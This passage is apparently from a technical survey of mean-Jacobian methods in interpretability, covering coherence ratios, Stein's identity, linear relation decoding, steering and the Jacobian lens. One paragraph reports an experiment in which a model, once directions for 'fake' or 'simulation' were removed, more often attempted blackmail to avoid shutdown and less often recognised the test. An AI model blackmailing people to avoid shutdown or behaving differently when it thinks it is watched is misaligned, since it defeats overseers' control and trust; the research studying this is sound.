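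The ratio can look too high for two reasons. First, N unrelated Jacobians of equal size have a ratio of about 1/N rather than 0, so eight of them would give about 0.125 by chance. Replacing the ratio R with (NR − 1)/(N − 1) corrects for this. Second, the skip connection adds the same identity matrix to every Jacobian. Suppose the Jacobians of a layer's updates average to zero, and each scales a random change by a factor of about 0.5. The ratio is then 0 without the skip connection but 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 with it, although the mean contains no information about the updates.

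A sub-network can also be consistent in some directions but not in others. For example, its Jacobian might leave the first input coordinate unchanged and randomly flip the sign of the second. The overall ratio of 0.5 doesn't show that the first direction is perfectly coherent and the second perfectly incoherent. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate ratio for each direction v as the length of the mean response to v divided by the mean length of the responses. The paper is about the Jacobian lens, a mean Jacobian that the next section covers, but the definition applies to any sub-network.

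Even a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the mean Jacobian has typical gains. Suppose the Jacobian is diagonal, with gains 3 and 1 on half the inputs and 1 and 3 on the rest. The ratio is 8/10 = 0.8, but the mean has gains of 2 and 2, so it amplifies both directions equally, while every individual Jacobian amplifies one direction three times as much as the other. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that if all the Jacobians share the same singular directions and the same steeply falling list of gains, but the gains are assigned to the directions at random, the mean approaches a matrix whose gains are all equal. The effective rank of a mean Jacobian can thus be much higher than that of any Jacobian in the average. It can also be lower, if averaging preserves one shared direction and cancels the rest.

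The order of averaging and multiplying matters too. Suppose one layer rotates its input by +90 or −90 degrees, equally often, depending on the text, and the next layer always rotates by the same angle as the first. Together they rotate every input by 180 degrees. But each layer's mean Jacobian is zero, so the product of the means is zero. This is a reason for caution about the narrowing through depth that Fernando and Guitchounts found by multiplying averaged layer Jacobians. To describe what several layers do together, it's better to compute the Jacobian across all of them at each input and then average.

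### The mean Jacobian and the best linear fit

There is another way to summarise a sub-network with one matrix, which is to ignore derivatives and fit a line. Least squares chooses the matrix W and constant b that minimise the average of |f(x) − Wx − b|², and the solution is

W = Cov(f(x), x) C⁻¹,

where C is the activation covariance. W depends on the outputs at the actual inputs, whereas M depends on the slopes there. Why should they agree?

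With one input and one output, integration by parts connects the two. If x has density p, the average slope is

∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx,

provided that f(x)p(x) goes to zero at both ends. Since p′ = p · (log p)′, the right side is minus the average of f(x) times (log p)′(x). Statisticians call the derivative of log p the score. With many inputs and outputs, the same argument applies to each entry of the Jacobian and gives the score identity:

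average of J(x) = −average of f(x)s(x)ᵀ, where s(x) is the gradient of log p(x).

For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance C, the score is −C⁻¹(x − μ). Substituting this gives

M = average of f(x)(x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹ = Cov(f(x), x) C⁻¹ = W.

For Gaussian inputs, then, the mean Jacobian is exactly the least-squares slope, however nonlinear f is. This result is due to the statistician Charles Stein. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) use it in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* to explain why a mean Jacobian can be a good linear readout.

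The function f(x) = x³ is a simple check. Its derivative is 3x², so the mean derivative for a standard normal input is 3. The least-squares slope is the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x², which is also 3. The table adds two other distributions and the derivative at the mean input, which some studies use in place of the mean derivative.

| Distribution of x | Derivative at the mean input | Mean derivative | Least-squares slope |
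|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Normal, with standard deviation 1 for 99% of inputs and 10 for 1% | 0 | 5.97 | 152 |

In the last row, rare large inputs raise the mean derivative from 3 to about 6 but raise the slope to 152, because the few points with huge outputs dominate the least-squares fit. Ostrow and colleagues therefore object that the Gaussian argument doesn't apply to transformers, which have the outlier dimensions and massive activations described earlier.

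Yan and colleagues anticipate this objection and derive a formula for the gap. They write the score as its Gaussian part plus a remainder, s(x) = −C⁻¹(x − μ) + r(x), and obtain

W − M = average of (f(x) − mean of f) r(x)ᵀ.

The gap thus depends on how the output covaries with the departure from a Gaussian shape. If f is linear, the gap is zero for any distribution. In Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, Yan and colleagues estimated both this gap and the error that remains with the best possible slope. Both were smaller when the starting layer was closer to the final layer.

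The formula fails for the uniform row of the table, where the gap is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The score is zero between −1 and 1, so the remainder is r(x) = 3x and the formula predicts a gap of +0.6. The prediction is wrong because the density drops abruptly to zero at the edges, so integration by parts leaves a boundary term of 1, which the derivation assumes is zero. The formula is also at best approximate for transformer activations just after an RMSNorm without learned weights. These vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere and have no density in the full space.

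Yan and colleagues also add the squared size of W − M to the remaining error of the best fit, which is valid only if the inputs are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The first term measures a difference between matrices, while the second measures a difference between outputs. Using M instead of the best fit actually adds an error equal to the sum of the diagonal entries of (W − M)C(W − M)ᵀ. In the uniform example, the mean squared error is 0.023 for the best fit and 0.076 for the mean derivative, but the sum Yan and colleagues use gives 0.183 for the mean derivative.

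A more basic problem would remain even if activations were perfectly Gaussian. Yan and colleagues treat the output as a function of a single activation, but the output of any sub-network that includes attention also depends on activations at other token positions. Suppose the output is y = x + 2c, where x is the activation we study and c is an activation at an earlier position. The derivative of y with respect to x is 1 at every input. If x and c are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, the least-squares slope of y on x is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is twice the derivative even though y is linear in x and c.

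The slope is larger because x carries information about c. The slope is the right number for guessing y from x, but predicting what happens if we change x and hold c fixed requires the Jacobian. Activations at different positions of one text are usually correlated, so we should expect gaps between the slope and the Jacobian in any part of a transformer that mixes positions, but not in an MLP block at one position.

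### What the second moment says about variance

Outside of interpretability, researchers have long used the second moment to find which inputs of a complicated model matter. For a model with one output, such as an engineering simulation, the second moment is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient. Its diagonal entries, the mean squared derivatives with respect to each input, are called derivative-based sensitivity measures.

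What connects these derivatives to the variation of the output is the Poincaré inequality:

variance of f(x) ≤ K × average of |∇f(x)|².

The constant K depends only on the distribution of the inputs, and is 1 for a standard normal distribution. For x³ with a standard normal input, the variance is 15 and the mean squared derivative is 27, so the inequality is strict. For a linear function of the same input, the two sides are equal.

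For standard normal inputs, the squared mean derivative is a lower bound on the variance, because it equals the variance that the best linear fit explains. For x³, the squared mean derivative is 9, the variance is 15, and the upper bound, the mean squared derivative, is 27. Applying the Poincaré inequality to the difference between f and its linear fit shows that the unexplained variance is at most E‖J‖² − ‖M‖². When the coherence ratio is close to 1, the function is therefore close to linear over the whole distribution, not only around each input.

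The second output of the running example, 2x_1² + 5x_2, shows why both summaries are useful. Its mean gradient is (0, 5), and its mean squared derivatives are 16 and 25. The inputs x_1 and x_2 contribute 8 and 25 to its variance. If we used only the mean gradient, we would discard x_1, which accounts for 24% of the variance. With the mean squared derivatives we would keep x_1, although they overstate its importance by a factor of two.

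The active subspace method applies the same idea to directions instead of single inputs. It computes the eigenvectors of the second moment, keeps those with large eigenvalues, and fits a function of the kept directions alone. For (x_1 + x_2)² with standard normal inputs, the mean gradient is zero. The second moment has all four entries equal to 8, so its eigenvalues are 16 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). One direction is enough, and the method finds it. With standard normal inputs, the Poincaré inequality also limits the damage from dropping directions, since the best function of the remaining ones has a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. The method doesn't provide that function, which has to be fitted separately. (A later section uses directions of this kind as coordinates for activations.)

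All of this relies on a moderate value of K, and K can be enormous if the inputs form separate clusters. Suppose an activation is always very close to −1 or +1, and the sub-network switches steeply at 0, outputting −1 for one cluster and +1 for the other. The derivative is almost zero at every input in the data, so its mean and second moment are near zero too, yet the output depends entirely on the activation and has a variance of 1. Activations that record discrete facts, such as whether the text is in French, could plausibly behave like this. Activation patching between the two clusters solves this problem.

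### The average gradient outer product

In machine learning, the second moment is called the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that it describes how neural networks learn features. They hypothesized that training makes WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, roughly proportional to the AGOP of the network's output with respect to that layer's input, or to a power of that AGOP. The layer would then amplify each input direction according to how much the output depends on that direction.

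The chain rule accounts for part of the relation between WᵀW and the AGOP. If g is the gradient with respect to Wx, then the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg, so the AGOP is WᵀGW, where G is the average of ggᵀ, used earlier to summarise the downstream gradient. Because W appears twice in this product, the AGOP is zero along any direction that W maps to zero, whether or not the network has been trained. The hypothesis is therefore a claim about G, namely that it does not weight some of the directions W writes to so heavily that the AGOP is no longer proportional to WᵀW. A high correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP is convincing only when compared with a baseline, such as the correlation for the same W with a randomly rotated G.

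Radhakrishnan and colleagues also supported the idea by building learning algorithms that don't use a neural network. These algorithms repeatedly fit a function, compute its AGOP, and use the result to rescale the inputs for the next fit. They learned features similar to those of neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues (2024) later used the same procedure to learn modular arithmetic, and saw the sudden improvement on unseen examples that researchers had studied in neural networks. This suggests that the second moment is a useful guide for learning, but it doesn't show that gradient descent in a language model uses it in the same way.

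### Linear relation decoding

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of a mean Jacobian in language models. It examines how models recall facts, using relations such as "plays the instrument", which connects a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet). It tests whether one linear map per relation could replace everything the model does between an intermediate layer, where it has already gathered information about the subject, and the final layer, where it predicts the object.

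For each relation, they proceeded as follows:

1. Choose eight subject–object pairs and write a prompt for each, with the other seven pairs in front as examples.
2. Take the activation s at the last token of the subject and the final-layer activation o from which the model predicts the object.
3. Compute the Jacobian J of o with respect to s in each prompt, along with the constant o − Js.
4. Average the eight Jacobians to get W and the eight constants to get b.
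5. For a new subject, compute βWs + b, where β is a number greater than 1, and convert the result into a word with the model's own unembedding.

Hernandez and colleagues call the map faithful for a subject if its top word matches the full model's. They tested 47 relations, mainly on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, using only facts that the model predicted correctly. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations and was above chance for most of the rest, but for some, such as the CEO of a company, the linear map often disagreed with the model.

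A success rate of about half is impressive for a matrix computed from eight examples. Several alternatives did worse, including adding a constant vector to s, decoding s directly, and applying the method to the subject's embedding before any layer had processed it. So did a linear regression on the same eight examples. This makes sense because eight inputs differ from one another along at most seven independent directions, so the regression is constrained only along those, while each Jacobian contains the response to a change in every direction. The mean Jacobian can therefore need far fewer examples than the least-squares slope, even where the two agree in theory.

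The factor β deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the relation were exactly linear, β would be 1. Hernandez and colleagues found that W underestimates how much the output changes, and suggested that normalisation is responsible because it doesn't pass on changes in scale. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) explains what goes wrong without the correction. It rewrites the prediction as the average over the examples i of

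f(s_i) + βJ_i(s − s_i).

Only the second term depends on the new subject. At β = 1, the first term, which is the average output for the example subjects, dominates, and the map returns much the same object for every subject. A larger β amplifies the differences between subjects. This version adjusts the constant b along with β, whereas Hernandez and colleagues kept b fixed, so a given β isn't exactly equivalent in the two papers. In both, the need for β suggests that the mean Jacobian captures the direction of the change from one subject to another better than its size. Subjects are far apart, and *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) makes the related point that any smooth function has a derivative. The evidence for a linear map would therefore be success on objects outside the examples, rather than the existence of a Jacobian.

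Faithfulness is also a lenient test, since it checks only the first token of the top answer. A map can pass despite a large error in the output vector, particularly for relations with few possible objects. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) later defined faithfulness as the share of correct objects rather than as agreement with the model. The two definitions coincide only on facts that the model gets right.

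A stricter test is to use the map in reverse. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues use W to compute the change in s that should produce the desired change in o, add it to the activation, and run the real model from there. They invert only the largest gains of W, because dividing by the small ones would make poorly measured directions dominate the edit. They report that such edits can control the model's output, which is better evidence that W describes something the model uses.

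Much of the success probably comes from averaging Jacobians only over prompts about the same relation, which keeps the layers after s in a similar state. Averaging over prompts about instruments, capital cities and past tenses would mix the maps for different relations, which might partly cancel.

### How similar Jacobians are in practice

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* measured how much the Jacobians of one layer differ across ordinary text, because its steering method depends on this. The method pushes activations towards a target, such as less toxic text, and uses the layer Jacobians to predict how a change at one layer will affect later ones. Recomputing the Jacobians for each new prompt would be far too slow, so the method computes them once, at the average activation of a set of desirable prompts, and reuses them. Each is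 therefore the "derivative at the mean input" from the table above, not a mean Jacobian.

For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, the study compared 50 Jacobians in pairs. A similarity score from 0 to 1 compares the leading output directions of the two matrices, weighted by their gains. With unrelated prompts, scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in the middle. With prompts about a single concept, clouds, scores were around 0.5 in the middle layers and more consistent across depth. Similar patterns appeared in three other models. When the study mixed code with adversarial prompts or Japanese text, Jacobians were more similar within each type of text than between types.

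These scores ignore input directions, so they don't establish that one Jacobian can replace the rest. For example, a matrix J and its negative −J have a score of 1, although their mean is zero. A high score means that a layer's strongest responses tend to lie in the same output directions across inputs, but the same input change may still produce different responses. We could check this with the coherence ratio, preferably computed without the skip connection, which the study's Jacobians include.

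The study also derives a bound on how far the activations can stray from their intended path. If δ_k is the deviation at layer k, then

|δ_k| ≤ ‖Φ_{k,1}‖ |δ_1| + Σ_i ‖Φ_{k,i+1}‖ (|ε_i| + ½L_i|δ_i|²),

where the sum runs over the layers before k and ‖·‖ is the largest gain of a matrix. The matrix Φ_{k,i} carries a deviation from layer i to layer k, including the corrections that the steering method makes on the way. The term ε_i exists because the average activations at successive layers don't form a path that the model would take by itself. L_i measures the curvature of layer i. The error from reusing a fixed Jacobian enters through the last term, which grows with the square of the deviation.

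The bound would be guaranteed if L_i were known, but the study estimates L_i as the largest value observed in sampled runs, so a new prompt could exceed that estimate. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. The bound became looser with adversarial prompts or a change of language, although the steering remained stable.

The method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.18% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14% to 0.12% for Llama-3-8B. A simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reached 0.80% and 0.66%, so the Jacobians may have contributed to the improvement. The two controllers also differ in other ways, so confirming this would require running the same method with the identity matrix in place of each Jacobian.

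Ostrow and colleagues found a less favourable result over longer distances. They computed 768 Jacobians for each of four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts from 16 sources that included code, recipes, contracts and Wikipedia in six languages. Each Jacobian ran from the middle of the network to the last block, and from one token position to the next. In plots of the 100 largest gains and their directions, the mean Jacobian lies far from the individual ones.

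The two results are compatible. A Jacobian across half the network passes through many layers whose responses vary with the text, and a Jacobian between different positions gets no contribution from the skip connection, which links each position only to itself. Cancellation is therefore more likely in both cases than in a single layer at a single position. Distance in a plot also doesn't measure prediction error. The mean Jacobian could have unusual gains and still predict the average response well, as in the example where gains of 3 and 1 became 2 and 2.

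## The Jacobian lens for language models

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages Jacobians over ordinary text of all kinds, whereas Hernandez and colleagues averaged them over prompts about a single relation. Its sub-network is everything from a chosen layer ℓ to the final layer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their work is the largest test so far of what can be learned about a language model from a mean Jacobian.

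The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations they find with the lens have a similar function in Claude. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and the measurements below don't depend on the comparison.

### From an activation to a list of words

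The lens for layer ℓ is a single matrix,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t),

where h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at token position t, and t′ is either the same position or a later one. Each text has 128 tokens and therefore 8,256 such pairs of positions. The average runs over the pairs in each text and then over 1,000 texts similar to the model's training data.

To read an activation h, we multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last steps, which are normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

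readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. (The published code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If all pairs count equally, this only multiplies J_ℓ by a constant, which the normalisation removes.)

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts preserves a direction's consistent effects and reduces those that depend on the prompt. For example, a direction that stands for spiders might make the word "eight" more likely in a prompt about legs and "web" more likely in a prompt about silk. These effects vary between prompts, so each contributes little to the average. If the direction also tends to make the word "spider" more likely in many different texts, that effect remains.

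Each token q has its own direction in the stream at layer ℓ, given by its J-lens vector v_q = J_ℓᵀ w_q, where w_q is the token's row of W_U. The token's score before normalisation is w_q · (J_ℓ h) = v_q · h.

For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, J_ℓ has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "ant". The J-lens vectors are then (1, 0) for "spider" and (1, 1) for "ant". The activation h = (4, 1) gives "spider" a score of 4 and "ant" a score of 5, so "ant" ranks first. But h is also 3 times the spider vector plus the ant vector, which suggests that "spider" is the main content. The scores and the decomposition disagree because the two vectors are not orthogonal, so the spider component contributes 3 of the 5 points in the score for "ant".

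This is why Gurnee and colleagues often decompose an activation instead of ranking tokens. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors. They allow at most k vectors, usually no more than 25, and only non-negative coefficients. A search algorithm called gradient pursuit finds a combination that approximates the activation well. They call the set of all combinations within these limits the J-space, and the approximation is the activation's J-space part. It typically accounts for less than 10% of the variance.

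Changing the same coefficients edits the activation. In the example, swapping the coefficients 3 and 1 changes h from (4, 1) to (4, 3), and the scores become 4 for "spider" and 7 for "ant". In a real stream, the swap leaves the component of the activation perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged.

### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, which amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. In the example above, it would give "spider" a score of 4 and "ant" a score of 1. The logit lens works well near the output, where little computation remains, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in different directions. The tuned lens instead fits a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

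Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was small on two-step facts and word associations, and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens already gave "red" at 38% of the model's depth, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

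The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is the most accurate, and through most of the network the J-lens is less accurate than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want to see the intermediate concepts. That goal is reasonable, but the low accuracy also makes J_ℓ a poor substitute for the layers it replaces. On a given prompt, those layers turn "Mars" into "red", and the lens mostly omits that step.

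The comparison also showed that in the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix is almost the identity, and the tuned lens outperforms the logit lens almost entirely because of its constant vector. That vector is the same for every input, so a fitted map can improve predictions without decoding the activation any better.

### Swapping the word a model reports

In one experiment, researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the J-lens vector of the item the model was about to name with that of another item, for instance "Soccer" with "Rugby". They excluded replacement items that were already among the model's ten most likely outputs. The replacement item reached the top five in 88% of trials.

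To test whether any representation of rugby would have had this effect, they took the activation for "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. They then repeated the swap with each part, rescaling all changes to the same size.

| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Targets that reached the top five |
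|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

When they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, the remainder had no effect. Its few successes had apparently come from later layers converting it into J-space content.

These numbers are striking, but there are two reasons to be careful with them. First, the rescaling favours the J-space part. With 6.5% of the squared length, it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so rescaling enlarges it almost four times relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore compares the effects of equally large changes in the two parts, rather than their effects at their natural sizes.

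Second, much of the result follows from how the lens is constructed. The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is by definition the direction that raises the score of "Rugby" fastest on average. The remainder is almost perpendicular to the vectors used in the decomposition, so if the "Rugby" vector is among them, a linear approximation predicts that the remainder hardly changes the score of "Rugby". The new finding is that this averaged linear prediction still holds for large changes on particular prompts.

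### Swapping intermediate concepts

Stronger evidence comes from swaps that change the model's answer when the answer is not one of the swapped words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" at intermediate layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. The lens is designed to find directions that make the model output "ant", but its definition doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model will use such a direction to determine the number of legs.

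On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the spider vector contains some of the vector for "8".

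Gurnee and colleagues also constructed a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. The J-space part of these vectors held 10–15% of the variance. Swapping only this part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors did. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of prompts, and in 6% when the J-space coordinates were held fixed. So the remainder matters more here than it did for naming an item, although most of its effect still passes through the J-space.

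The experimenters also tested whether different parts of the model can use the same vector. They applied one swap, such as "France" with "China", to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer, and 101 did so at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They failed most often when the lens had shown little of the original concept.

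### Computations that bypass the lens

Some computations don't seem to use J-lens directions even when the relevant word appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often in both cases, so its appearance there doesn't establish that the current task depends on it.

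The lens can also miss information that a model is using. A model that continues text with lines of fixed width must keep track of how long each line is. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the prompt asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

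A broader experiment removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero at the strongest setting. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text was almost unchanged. On translation, summarisation and poetry, performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

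The lens may also help check what a model is responding to. In a fictional scenario that tests whether a model will blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Sonnet 4.5 then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. The researchers don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch bad behaviour, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass it.

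The paper lists several other limitations. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated words, though an appendix proposes vectors for longer phrases. The lens outputs a list of words, which doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, including almost all of those from the first third of the network. It is unclear whether these early layers contain nothing to read or the lens fails there.

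### How much the recipe matters

Gurnee and colleagues varied most of the lens's design choices on Sonnet 4.5. The default lens stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Freezing the attention patterns somewhat increased the effect of removing J-lens directions. Using the median of the Jacobians instead of the mean made little difference, and neither did leaving out the first few tokens of each text. With only ten texts, the lens did better than the logit and tuned lenses on the intermediate-concept tests, and more texts brought modest gains.

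The choice of position pairs matters more. Yan and colleagues measured the energy of the Jacobian, meaning its squared size, for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B. A small share of pairs held most of the energy. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one nearby, and others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

They then built lenses from selected pairs only, using 200 texts for each. The next-token score in the table below is the average number of consecutive final layers at which the lens gives the correct next token. The concept score is the number of combinations of layer and position where an intermediate concept is among the top ten words.

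| Pairs in the average | Next-token score | Concept score, all six tasks | Concept score, multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Keeping only the top 10–20% of pairs by energy raised the average concept score by about 18%. Dropping low-energy pairs can change the lens substantially because the lens is a plain average, while energy is a squared quantity. If 10% of the pairs have Jacobians of size 10 and the rest have size 1, the rest hold only 8% of the energy but can contribute up to 47% of the average. If their effects are mostly inconsistent, dropping them makes the average less noisy.

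However, every energy filter slightly lowered the score on multi-step questions, where seeing intermediate concepts would help most. These questions are also the only task on which the lens without same-position pairs did better than the lens with only those pairs. This suggests that for such questions, effects on later positions carry information that same-position effects don't. It would be premature to adopt the filter as a default, because the results come from one model and the concept score doesn't penalize showing a concept where it is irrelevant.

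### Which directions survive the averaging

A direction can have a strong effect in every text and still be missing from the lens because its effects cancel. Ostrow and colleagues, whose direction-by-direction coherence ratio appeared in the previous section, split this cancellation into two stages. Take an input direction v of length one, and record the response to it in each context at each later position. The length of J_ℓ v is then the product of three factors:

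- Magnitude, a, is the average length of all these responses.
- Lag coherence, ρ_τ, measures agreement between positions. Average the responses over positions within each context, and divide the average length of the results by a.
- Context coherence, ρ_c, measures agreement between contexts. Average over contexts as well, and divide the length of the result by the average length from the previous step.

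Suppose all responses lie along one output direction. In one context they are 4 and 2 at two successive positions, and in another they are 1 and −3. The magnitude is (4 + 2 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.5. The averages within the two contexts are 3 and −1, whose average size is 2, so ρ_τ = 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so ρ_c = 1/2 = 0.5. The gain of the lens along v is the product 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

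The formula holds for any set of Jacobians because the denominators cancel, so it is not a discovery about language models. It does specify what the lens selects, because the largest singular value of J_ℓ belongs to the direction with the largest product of the three factors. A document's topic should have an advantage over a part of speech, since the topic affects many later words in a similar way, while the part of speech changes with every word. A token's J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the input singular vectors. Each weight is the singular value times the match between the corresponding output direction and the token's unembedding vector.

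None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary. Ostrow and colleagues use this to explain why the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance. But their proof shows that the share could be anything from almost zero to almost one, so the theory doesn't predict the observed figure.

They tested the theory on an artificial task with three hidden quantities, each of which moves around a ring of states. The tokens reveal the states only some of the time, so a good predictor has to remember them. The best possible predictor is known for this task, which gives an exact formula for the weight of each quantity in the lens. Without random drift, the weight is

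λr / |1 − r e^{iθ}|, with r = λ(1 − ε),

where λ is the probability that the quantity continues its regular motion instead of jumping to a random state, θ is the angle it moves per step, and ε is the probability that a token reveals it. With λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the weight is 3.84 for a quantity that stays in place, 0.57 for one that makes a quarter turn at each step, and 0.40 for one that makes a half turn.

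Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on this task and varied one factor at a time. When they varied λ, the lens ordered the quantities as predicted in every training run. When they varied the speed of rotation, the order was as predicted in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. In the third test, a token's meaning depended on a key in the previous token, so the effect of one quantity should have cancelled completely across contexts. The order was again as predicted, but the results were noisier, and that quantity had much higher context coherence in the transformers than in the ideal predictor.

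The theory also suggests a family of new lenses. The ordinary lens gives every later position the same weight. An ω-J-lens multiplies the response τ positions later by e^{−iωτ} before averaging, which selects effects that oscillate at frequency ω. For example, a response that alternates between 1 and −1 averages to zero under the ordinary lens, but with ω = π every other sign flips and the average has size 1. In the artificial task, each quantity received the most weight when ω was close to its speed of rotation. Such lenses might isolate syntax in real models, but so far this is only a proposal.

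This theory differs from the lens that Anthropic uses because Ostrow and colleagues start their average at the next position, which leaves out an activation's effect on its own position. In the experiments on Qwen3-8B, same-position Jacobians alone gave 91% of the full lens's average concept score. The three-factor formula can easily include them, but the artificial task didn't test that case.

### Reproductions and looped models

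The original experiments used Anthropic's own models. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated them on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers, and on two looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn has two initial layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these tests, and two final layers.

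| Experiment | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped item reaches the top five | 88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swapping the intermediate concept changes a two-step answer | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One swap works across many questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Model names a concept added to its activations | most trials | never | 31% | never |

The swaps worked on Qwen at rates similar to Claude's. Huginn scored low on the second and third tests partly because it answered only 28% and 44% of those questions correctly even without any intervention. In the fourth test, the experimenters add a J-lens vector to the activations and ask the model whether it detects a foreign thought. This test did not replicate on Qwen, where the added word never ranked higher than 173rd.

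The results also differ in how many listed words the lens shows at once. Wang and Reid found 0.7 words on Qwen, while the original experiment found about six for lists of unrelated words. Wang and Reid compared their result with a figure of about 25 for Claude, but that is the number of J-lens vectors active at one position, not the number of remembered words, so the real disagreement is probably smaller than their comparison suggests.

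The looped models show how well a mean Jacobian works across many layers. Over 39 layers, the typical gain of Qwen's mean Jacobian, measured as ‖J‖ divided by the square root of the stream's width, was only 0.46, and the top word in the readout matched the model's output 2% of the time. Yet on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens still recovered "Italy". The coherence theory would predict this if most effects cancel over long distances while a few consistent ones survive, although one riddle is weak evidence.

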